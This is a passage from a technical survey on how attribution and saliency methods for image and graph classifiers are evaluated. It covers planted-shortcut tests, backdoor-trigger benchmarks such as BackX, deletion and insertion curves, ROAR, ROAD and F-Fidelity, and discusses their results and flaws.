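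- **Input dependence rate:** the share of images in which the scene network's attribution is lower for the object than for the piece of scene it covers.
- **Input independence rate:** the share of images in which a region's attribution changes by less than 10% when the tester adds a dog-like patch designed to leave the output almost unchanged.

Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the attribution methods, and Grad-CAM and the gradient did best on the other two measures. Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for both networks, much as it did in the randomisation tests. In over 80% of images, most of the other methods scored a dog that left the output unchanged much higher than the scene behind it. Some of those scores may still be accurate, because a patch can leave the output unchanged when the effects of its parts cancel out, and Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores.

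They also trained ten scene networks on data in which a dog appeared in every image of one scene class, of two classes, and so on up to all ten. When only bamboo forests contained the dog, removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every class contained it, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely tracked how much its removal lowered accuracy. Even when the dog identified bamboo forests perfectly, the network still recognised most of them without it, so other tests of this kind can't assume that a network relies heavily on a planted feature just because the feature predicts the class.

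In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) treated the planted feature as the only thing a correct attribution should highlight. They placed every bird on a sky background and every dog on a bamboo forest background, then trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly with no animal present. The team used the similarity measure SSIM to compare the maps from 15 attribution methods with two masks. One mask put all the importance on the background, and the other weighted that mask by the method's own attribution for the background alone.

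All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the weighted mask, and the team concluded that attributions can identify a background shortcut. On the plain mask, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. One of them, VarGrad, had the highest score on the weighted mask. High scores on the weighted mask are weak evidence because a method can get them by scoring the same background the same way twice, which an edge detector would also do.

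The 97% has a similar problem. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on the animals alone and on the backgrounds alone. Accuracy on the backgrounds does not show that the network ignored the animal, so a map that highlighted the bird could have been correct. Also, a background with the dog cut out still contains the dog's outline.

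### Making the shortcut necessary

Zhou and colleagues made the original features less informative, so that a network would need the shortcut to reach high accuracy. They kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, then added the shortcut by altering only the images in one of the new classes. A two-class network that ignores the shortcut has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 1/2$, the original image gives no information about the label, and such a network would have a probability of about $10^{-44}$ of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images.

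Zhou and colleagues also count every region that any alteration could affect, because a network can use a feature's absence. If images of one class have a watermark at the top and images of the other have it at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the empty top edge, and an attribution to that edge would be correct. They point out that BAM and the debugging tests did not allow for this.

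Their images came from pairs of bird species that are easily confused. The five alterations were a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noisy pixels. They trained 100 networks with $r = 1/2$ and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. The measure was the share of absolute attribution inside the altered region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

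The share of attribution that falls inside the region containing the planted feature should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came near that. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, where a map with equal scores everywhere would get 40%. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, so a user could easily misread the reason for a negative prediction. The share should also have risen as accuracy rose during training, but it clearly did so only for SHAP on watermarks.

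When $r$ is above 1/2, the birds provide some information, and the expected share depends on how one divides the credit. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values of accuracy. A perfect network has an accuracy of 1 with the alteration, at most $r$ with the birds alone and 1/2 with neither, so the alteration's share of the credit is at least

$$\frac{\frac12\left[(1 - \frac12) + (1 - r)\right]}{1 - \frac12} = 1.5 - r$$

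At $r = 0.7$ this is 80%. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but no method showed this trend for the other alterations.

Features outside the altered region can contribute to the network's high accuracy, although Zhou and colleagues argue that they cannot. For example, a network can better judge whether the centre of a photograph has been darkened by comparing it with the edges, which show how bright the scene was. The edges act as suppressors, meaning that the output depends on them even though they alone have no relation to the label. Some of the attribution outside the region may therefore be correct, especially when the alteration changes brightness or colour. This is less plausible when the alteration is a watermark.

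### Detection and false alarms

In all of these tests, the tester already knows the shortcut and checks whether the map points to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who does not know what to look for. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

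The experiments used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The networks were a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50. Each shortcut marked a single class. Two of the shortcuts, a hospital tag and a pair of vertical stripes, were easy to see. The third was a blur applied to the background.

To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, the team took images that it did not assign to the shortcut's class $j$, added the shortcut and counted how many switched to that class:

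$$\Pr\big[f(x\text{ with shortcut}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

Networks scoring above 0.85 counted as shortcut networks. Normal networks had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. This score is a better check than accuracy because it measures the shortcut's effect on the prediction. It also provides a network known not to rely on the feature, which the earlier tests lacked.

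The team then compared maps by SSIM in three ways:

- **Known-shortcut detection** compares the shortcut network's map of an image that contains the shortcut with a mask of the shortcut alone. A high score is good.
- **False alarm** compares the normal network's map of such an image with the same mask. A high score is bad, because this network does not use the shortcut. (A second version uses the shortcut network's map in place of the mask.)
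- **Cause for concern** compares the two networks' maps of an image without the shortcut. A high score means that someone who sees only such images gets no warning.

| Method | Tag on hands: detection | Tag on hands: false alarm | Tag on dogs: detection | Tag on dogs: false alarm | Blur on hands: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
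| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

All four methods detected the tag moderately well or better, but none detected the blur. The false alarms make the detection scores for the tag much less impressive. On the dog photographs, the gradient's map matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it, so a highlighted tag is almost no evidence that the network uses it. SSIM also increases when a map and a mask are blank in the same places, so these scores may overstate how clearly the maps marked the tag. But this affects both networks, so it does not explain why their scores were so similar.

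The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. For the tag on hand X-rays, they were 0.35 to 0.39 for the three gradient methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods would not alert a user to an unknown tag, but 0.35 is only weak similarity by their rule of thumb, so the maps differed. The maps of two normal networks trained separately might differ as much, but the measure doesn't include that comparison. In any case, the engineer in the example has only one network and cannot compare its maps with those of a normal one.

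A 2026 experiment gives stronger evidence of false alarms. *Feature salience* used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to train networks under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The networks trained under the first condition relied on the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar test images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

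The experiment then measured the average attribution in the watermarked area relative to the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while the training condition explained at most 3%. All five methods highlighted the watermark even for networks trained on images without watermarks. One of the methods was LRP, with the same settings that had highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses in a well-known 2019 case. The network in that case did rely on the watermark, but the map might have looked much the same if it had not.

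Some of these highlights correctly show what the model responds to, since a network may react to a watermark even if it never saw one in training. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had them. The maps also used absolute values, which discard any difference in sign between the three conditions. But a highlight that appears under all three conditions does not help a developer tell whether the network learned a shortcut.

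### What users did with the maps

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw images, predictions and attributions, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend the model. For a normal model, the median ratings were 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a model that relied on the background, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the attributions did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mostly because its predictions were wrong.

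NeurIPS reviews of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) criticised parts of this design. One reviewer noted that participants could choose only one reason for their rating, so someone who used both the prediction and the map would probably name the more obvious one. Another called SSIM an ad hoc measure, and a third objected that the paper used results from image classifiers to draw conclusions about explanations in general.

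The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Adebayo and colleagues told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, the training examples that most influenced a prediction, or predictions alone. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

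| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Shortcut model, uninformed | Shortcut model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among the uninformed participants, every kind of explanation lowered the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Knowing about possible shortcuts did not lower the median rating among participants shown SmoothGrad, even though its maps can mark a visible tag. Only informed participants shown TCAV rejected the model, and TCAV requires the user to name the concept first.

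### Why confirming is easier than discovering

Adebayo and colleagues advise users who suspect a shortcut to confirm it by computing attributions for the class it goes with, on images that contain it. These users know which image to open, which output to explain and where to look. A user with no suspicion has to get all three right by luck, and then recognise that the model should not be relying on one of the many highlighted regions.

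An attribution map cannot highlight a feature that is missing from the image, even when its absence leads to the error. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network that had learned to rely on a planted patch often mistook sheep for cows when the patch was missing. The paper traces the prediction to pixels in the training images, where the patch does appear. Attribution maps also show only the location of what the network relies on. If a map highlights a blurred background, the user still has to guess whether the network responds to the blur, the colours or the objects there.

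A developer who already suspects a particular feature can compare predictions on the same images with and without it, as Zhou and colleagues note. The 2022 study used this comparison to establish that its networks used the shortcuts. It is simpler than using attribution maps, shows the feature's effect on the prediction directly, and avoids the maps' false alarms. Attributions would therefore be most valuable for finding shortcuts nobody suspects, but the evidence for them is weakest for that use.

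Several methods examine many maps together to try to make finding shortcuts less dependent on luck. SpRAy, described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), groups similar attribution maps so that a person can check each group for signs that the model uses an odd strategy. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages scores over labelled segments, which helps find a shortcut when its position varies between images, and found reliance on shortcuts that barely affected accuracy. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution and compares the rankings between networks with statistical tests.

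Pooling maps reduces the chance of overlooking a rare or moving shortcut, but it does not remove false alarms. If a method highlights every watermark, the watermarks will form a clear group whether or not the network uses them. The findings are therefore best treated as suspected shortcuts and tested by changing the feature. *UNMASK* (2026) includes this test for text classifiers, because a model may use only some of the attributes that correlate with the label.

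### Backdoor triggers as ground truth

A backdoor is a shortcut planted by an attacker. The attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training images and changes their labels to a target class, so that the trained network assigns any image with the trigger to that class. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used backdoors to build a test called BackX. The trigger was a partly transparent watermark in one version and an invisible pattern that differed for every image in another. The networks were ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet.

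The tester computes the attribution for the target class on an image with the trigger, then replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the same pixels from the clean original. If those pixels include the trigger, the network should return to its original prediction. BackX measures how often the network still predicts the target class, what share of the trigger's pixels are among the highest-scoring, and how far the scores for the target and true classes return to their clean values.

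Yang and colleagues argue that a benchmark should keep the model unchanged, use inputs like those in training, have a verifiable answer and respond to small differences between attributions. Deleting pixels produces images unlike those in training, and retraining the network means testing a different model. In BackX, a partly restored image lies between the clean image and the one with the trigger, and the network was trained on both kinds. Yang and colleagues rate BackX at 3.5 out of 4 on these criteria and no earlier benchmark above 3.

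The argument holds as a comparison with blacking out pixels, but it does not guarantee that the images are familiar. The proof assumes that the trigger changes the image by less than an ordinary network tolerates, which is more plausible for an invisible pattern than for a half-opaque watermark. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some shift remains.

The BackX benchmark compared nine methods. Those that score individual pixels, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, generally did better than Grad-CAM and FullGrad. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while methods that integrate gradients did best on traffic signs and were more consistent across datasets. Every method was better at lowering the target class's score than at restoring the true class's. BAM had ranked Grad-CAM first, but the two results are compatible because BAM averages scores over a large object, which suits a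 coarse map, while BackX requires the exact pixels.

Making the watermark more visible did not make it easier to find, so the background blur in the 2022 study may have been hard to detect because it covered so much of the image, not because it was faint. The good results for the invisible triggers call for some caution. Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of that test because restoring random pixels was enough to break such triggers on large images, and the same fragility could make the methods look better than they are on smaller images.

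BackX also shows how much a method's score depends on two settings that papers often don't state. One is whether to keep the signs of the attributions or take absolute values. Gradient methods consistently did better with absolute values. This makes sense because a dark pixel can be part of the trigger and still have a negative gradient, if darkening it raises the target score. Grad-CAM was hardly affected. For Integrated Gradients and related methods, absolute values helped less on datasets with darker images, which are closer to the usual black baseline.

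The other setting is which output to explain. A classifier computes a raw score $z_c$ for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities $p_c$ that sum to 1. The gradient of a probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

If a pixel raises every logit equally, its gradient is zero for the probability but not for the logit. Grad-CAM and FullGrad did better when explaining probabilities. Integration methods did better when explaining logits, as did gradient methods at locating the trigger. These differences shrank as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues used BackX both to choose the settings for each family and to rank the methods, so the ranking shows how the methods perform when tuned for this task. They may perform differently with a user's default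 settings.

### Using the feature, only the feature, or all of it

All these tests require knowing which features the network really uses. High accuracy with a planted feature is not enough to show that the network uses it, but adding the feature and seeing the prediction change is. In BackX, a CIFAR-10 network with a half-visible trigger assigned 100% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 0.8% for a clean network, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 94.3% to 92.8%.

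It is harder to show that the network uses only the shortcut. Random labels make the other features uninformative, but the network can still respond to those features or compare the shortcut with its surroundings. A backdoored network still recognises ordinary objects, and these may affect the target class's score in an image containing the trigger.

The network may also use only part of the feature. The watermark in Zhou and colleagues' images consisted of the letters "IMG" and four random digits, and a network could detect it from one letter. If it did, an attribution confined to that letter would be correct and would get the maximum Attr% score, but it would score lower on BackX's count of trigger pixels. Restoring pixels has a different weakness, because if either half of a trigger is enough, restoring one half doesn't change the output, as in the OR example.

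Some recent tests vary how much the model relies on the shortcut, instead of assuming that it relies on it entirely or not at all. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained networks at four shortcut rates and measured each network's accuracy on clean images, which falls as the network depends more on the shortcut. Attribution to the real content should fall along with accuracy. For the paper's own method, which scores concepts instead of pixels, the correlation between the two was 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. None of the three variants of a competing method tracked the reliance consistently on both datasets. Testers can compute this correlation without knowing exactly how much the shortcut contributes, but they can't use it to tell whether any single map is right.

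*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027; presented in August 2026) replaces the trained network with a convolutional network or vision transformer built so that every pixel's contribution is known exactly. The attribution methods tested often highlighted every instance of a concept when only some contributed to the output. They also failed to explain predictions that depended on a feature's absence, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' result for missing watermarks. Building the network removes doubt about what it uses, but the results may not hold for trained networks, because the experiments with handcrafted models found that error rates can change greatly between the two.

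## Deleting the highlighted features and measuring the damage

Deletion tests remove the features that an attribution method scores highest and measure how far the model's output falls. They need no planted shortcuts or annotated images, so they work on any model and dataset. They are the most widely used way to compare attribution methods.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018), which introduced an attribution method of the same name, defined the two scores that many papers still report. Suppose an image consists of four patches, and a model gives the class "goldfish" a probability of 0.1 when all four are blank. Patch A adds 0.5, B adds 0.2, C adds 0.1 and D adds nothing, so the intact image gets 0.9. An attribution method ranks the patches A, B, C, D. The deletion test has three steps:

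1. Blank out the patches one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and record the probability each time. Here it goes from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.
2. Plot these values against the share of the image deleted.
3. Calculate the area under the curve, which is 0.30.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. The reverse ranking gets 0.70. The insertion test starts from the blank image and restores the patches in order of score, so the probability goes from 0.1 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. In this test a large area is good, and the ranking A, B, C, D gets 0.70. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes a version that starts from a blurred copy of the image instead of a blank image.

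These tests appear to need no ground truth because they check the explanation against the model's own output. If an image patch mattered, removing it should lower that output. In one *RISE* example, hiding only about 4% of the pixels changed the classification.

But each test has its own definition of importance. Insertion favors features that are sufficient for a high output, and deletion favors features that are necessary for it. Take a model that outputs 0.6 if patch A or patch B is present and adds 0.4 if C is present. The ranking A, C, B has the highest possible insertion area, 0.70, because A alone is enough for 0.6. It also has the worst possible deletion area, again 0.70, because deleting A changes nothing while B remains. The ranking C, A, B is best for deletion, but neither ranking is wrong about the model.

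Real methods show a similar split. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that its own method does best on deletion, while RISE does best on insertion. Sharper maps help with deletion, and coarser maps help with insertion.

A method can also get a top score partly because it is built on the same measure as the test. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explainer directly on the deletion and insertion scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that Value Zeroing, which scores features by the effect of setting them to zero, should in theory set the upper limit on both tests when they measure the change in probability.

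### A partly deleted input is unlike the training data

The main flaw is that a photograph full of blank patches resembles nothing the network saw in training, so the network's confidence may fall because the image is strange rather than because evidence is missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) reports that replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.5%, so the images still contained most of the information, but the original network could not use it.

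The size of the effect depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to this choice in both the deletion and insertion tests. According to *Making Sense of Dependence*, the choice affects insertion more because insertion starts from an artificial image, while the first steps of deletion stay close to the real one. People can also manipulate explanations because a model can behave differently on real and altered inputs.

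Hooker and colleagues also used artificial data to argue that deletion without retraining is misleading, but that example is less clear. They gave a linear model 16 features, of which four carried information about the label, and deleted the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly, although this was supposedly the worst possible ranking. However, all 16 features shared a noise term, so the 12 were suppressor variables, which the model used to cancel noise in the other four. The drop in accuracy therefore correctly reflected the model's dependence on them.

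### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues addressed this by retraining the network after every deletion, a procedure they called ROAR (remove and retrain). For each attribution method, they scored every pixel in the training and test images, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch. Because the new network has been trained on images with blanked pixels, low accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels held information about the class. They tested 18 methods and variants on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes), training five networks each time. For comparison, they included a random ranking and the Sobel edge filter, neither of which uses the model.

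The table shows ImageNet accuracy after deleting the top 90% of pixels, where lower is better. The last column comes from a companion experiment that kept only the top 10%, where higher is better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from noisy copies of the image before averaging them.

| Ranking | Top 90% deleted | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Sobel filter | 65.9% | 65.8% |
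| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |

Once at least 30% of the pixels were deleted, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random deletion on all three datasets. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. On Birdsnap, accuracy fell only from 66.7% on intact images to 65.0% with 90% of the pixels deleted. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy gradients, clearly beat random deletion.

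The last column suggests that these three popular methods did badly because ROAR left other informative pixels in the images. A network trained on only the top 10% of pixels from Integrated Gradients did better than one trained on a random 10%, so the highlighted pixels were informative. The pixels at the bottom of the ranking were informative too, and many of them had strongly negative scores, which ROAR deletes last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which removes the signs, the three methods did slightly better than random.

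Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this the Sign issue and show how it arises. Suppose part of a kite raises the raw score for "kite" by 1 and the raw score for "parachute" by 2. If both classes started at a probability of 0.50, the probability of "kite" falls to 0.27, so a correct attribution for that probability gives the part a negative value. ROAR therefore leaves the part in the picture, and the retrained network learns to recognise kites by it.

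The replacement colour may also have disadvantaged Integrated Gradients. Hooker and colleagues computed its scores relative to a black image but replaced deleted pixels with the average colour. A black pixel therefore always scored zero, even if changing it to the average colour would have removed evidence. Cai and colleagues argue that a test should use the same baseline as the method.

### Copies of a feature

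Retraining can also mislead when features are redundant. Suppose features $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal the label, $x_3$ is noise, and the trained model is $f = x_1$. A correct attribution gives all the credit to $x_1$. But if a tester deletes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model uses $x_2$ and accuracy stays at 100%, so the only feature the original model used appears worthless. The rankings $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and $x_2, x_1, x_3$ also get identical scores, although the second starts with a feature the original model doesn't use. Deleting without retraining would distinguish them, because only deleting $x_1$ would lower the original model's accuracy.

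Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend deleting many different shares of the features, so that a sudden fall in accuracy shows when the last copy disappears. This reveals the redundancy but doesn't identify which copy the original model relied on. The problem is serious for photographs because neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, which helps explain how a network could reach 63.5% accuracy with a random tenth of them. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy did not fall for Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP until 70% of the pixels were gone.

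ROAR therefore comes closer to measuring how much a network could learn about the class from the remaining pixels than to measuring what the original network used, and the two can differ.

### The shape of the hole gives away the class

The outline of deleted pixels can still contain information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution highlights the object, so the tester deletes it. The retrained network then uses the position of the hole to predict the class, so accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

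To measure this effect on CIFAR-10, they trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. For Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the masks were enough for almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. In terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, the outcome of the test breaks down into

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

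where $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after deletion. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third would offset the second if the mask were hard to see in the altered image, but a fixed fill colour makes the mask obvious, so the third term is close to zero.

Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), fills in the deleted pixels less conspicuously. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are missing too, the tester solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. The tester then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the smooth filling.

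The table compares how eight attribution methods rank under different versions of the test, using rank correlation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | ROAD filling |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting top or bottom pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Deleting top or bottom pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, top pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, bottom pixels first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

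When the holes are filled with a fixed colour, the versions of the test produce rankings that barely agree. With the ROAD filling, retraining hardly changes the ranking, so Rong and colleagues skip it and need less than 1% of ROAR's computing time. The higher agreement is good evidence that the holes were distorting the results, but it does not show that the new ranking is correct, because the versions could share another fault.

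Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that accuracy after retraining depends on the shape of the deleted area. They deleted half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, without using the model to choose which pixels to delete. The retrained network was 71% accurate when the deleted pixels were scattered, but only 28% accurate when they formed one random rectangle. With 90% deleted, accuracy was 62% for scattered pixels and 5% for a rectangle. A rectangle removes whole parts of a bird, while scattered deletions leave neighbouring pixels that show much the same thing as the missing ones.

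Blurring an attribution map makes the deleted regions more compact. Across 81 combinations of dataset, method and share of pixels deleted, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 and the ROAD score in 78. Song and colleagues prove that blurring cannot add information about the model, since it uses only the map, but it could still make a noisy map more accurate. The random rectangle is therefore clearer evidence that shape affects the scores, because neither random ranking contains any information about the model. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to delete whole objects. The shape of these methods' maps may therefore explain part of their success.

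### Later repairs for images

Cai and colleagues reverse the test by keeping the top-scoring pixels and deleting the rest. They then retrain only the network's final layer, which leaves most of the original model intact. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times as fast as full retraining. A second version deletes pixels in order of absolute score, which avoids the Sign issue. A method's overall result is the area between the two accuracy curves, and a larger area is better.

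| Data and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Integrated Gradients now comes first on four of the five networks. Cai and colleagues expected this from theory and treat the match as support for their test, but that reasoning is partly circular. Integrated Gradients also benefits from using the same baseline as the test. Keeping pixels leaves their outline visible, so the leak that Rong and colleagues discovered can now raise a method's score.

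The failure on the transformer is more informative because it was unexpected. One possible cause is that features cancel each other along the straight path from the baseline, the weakness that the hand-built cancellation network exposed. Adding noise to the points along the path raised the result on the transformer from 3.3 to 30.1.

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the network once for all attribution methods, using images with randomly chosen pixels removed so that the positions of the missing pixels carry no information about any method's maps. They then delete a random part of the highlighted region, never removing a larger share of the image than was removed during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning removed up to 100 of an image's 1,000 pixels and the method highlights 400, the test deletes at most 100 of those 400. The altered images are therefore closer to those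 used in training, but the fine-tuned network is not exactly the one the attributions explain.

To check the test, they needed attributions whose order of quality was known. They took maps from one method and replaced growing shares of them with noise, from 0% to 100%, assuming that more noise means a worse explanation. The table shows how well each test recovered this order when it deleted the highest-scoring pixels. A value of 1 means the order was fully recovered, and −1 means it was exactly reversed. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that deletes random parts of the highlighted region without fine-tuning.

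| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked noise above the real maps almost every time. Much of the improvement comes from deleting only part of the region, but in the hardest case it comes from fine-tuning. All four tests recovered the order perfectly in these settings when they deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first. Recovering this order is a minimum requirement for a test, because telling a map from a noisier copy of itself is easier than choosing between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, for which no order is known.

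### Deletion tests for graphs

The problem can be worse for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules made up of atoms (nodes) and bonds (edges). Removing one bond can produce an impossible molecule, whereas a slightly darker photograph is still a photograph. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that classifies a molecule as mutagenic, which is reasonable because the molecule contains an amino group. Given only a harmless carbon-chlorine fragment of the same molecule, the network still classifies it as mutagenic. A test that keeps only the highlighted part would therefore accept the fragment as a good explanation.

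*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) checked the standard test with three artificial explainers. One returned the dataset's accepted answer, another its inverse and the third random edges. The inverse got by far the best score on digits converted into graphs, and the random edges scored best on one synthetic dataset. The paper's own test instead deletes the highest-scoring edges, fine-tunes the network on the reduced graphs and measures its error. After fine-tuning, deleting the inverse's top edges did not raise the error, while deleting the accepted answer did.

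On six datasets, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and two methods designed for graphs did no better than random edges. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because on every dataset with an accepted answer except Benzene, deleting random edges did about as much damage as deleting the accepted answer. On those datasets, a good method could also do no better than random.

Fang and colleagues' test, OAR, keeps the highlighted part of a graph fixed, adds and removes edges at random elsewhere, and averages the change in the model's output. If the explanation is good, the prediction should stay steady. OAR uses a second network, trained to reconstruct graphs from the dataset, to give less weight to altered graphs that look unnatural. A simpler version, SimOAR, omits the second network and makes only a few changes at a time.

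To evaluate OAR, the team ranked six explainers by how much of the accepted answer each one found, then counted how many of the 15 pairs of explainers a test put in the same order. Random guessing would order about half the pairs correctly.

| Dataset | Keep only the explanation | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 (synthetic) | 73% | 100% | 93% |
| TR3 (synthetic) | 67% | 93% | 86% |
| Digits as graphs | 33% | 93% | 93% |
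| Mutagenic molecules | 73% | 100% | 80% |

These are large improvements, but the accepted answers describe how the data arose or what chemists know, and the network may have learned something else. OAR also shares a limitation with insertion, since an explanation containing just one of two fragments passes if either is enough for the prediction.

### Agreement between tests and the meaning of a good score

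Different tests often disagree about which method is best. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) examined this using reliability statistics from psychological testing. As Sarpong and Commey summarise the results, several popular metrics correlated only weakly with each other, and a method that ranked first on one often ranked last on another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) still finds that rankings can reverse between three common criteria: how much the output falls without the highlighted features, how well it is preserved with only those features, and how closely the attribution scores predict its response to small input changes.

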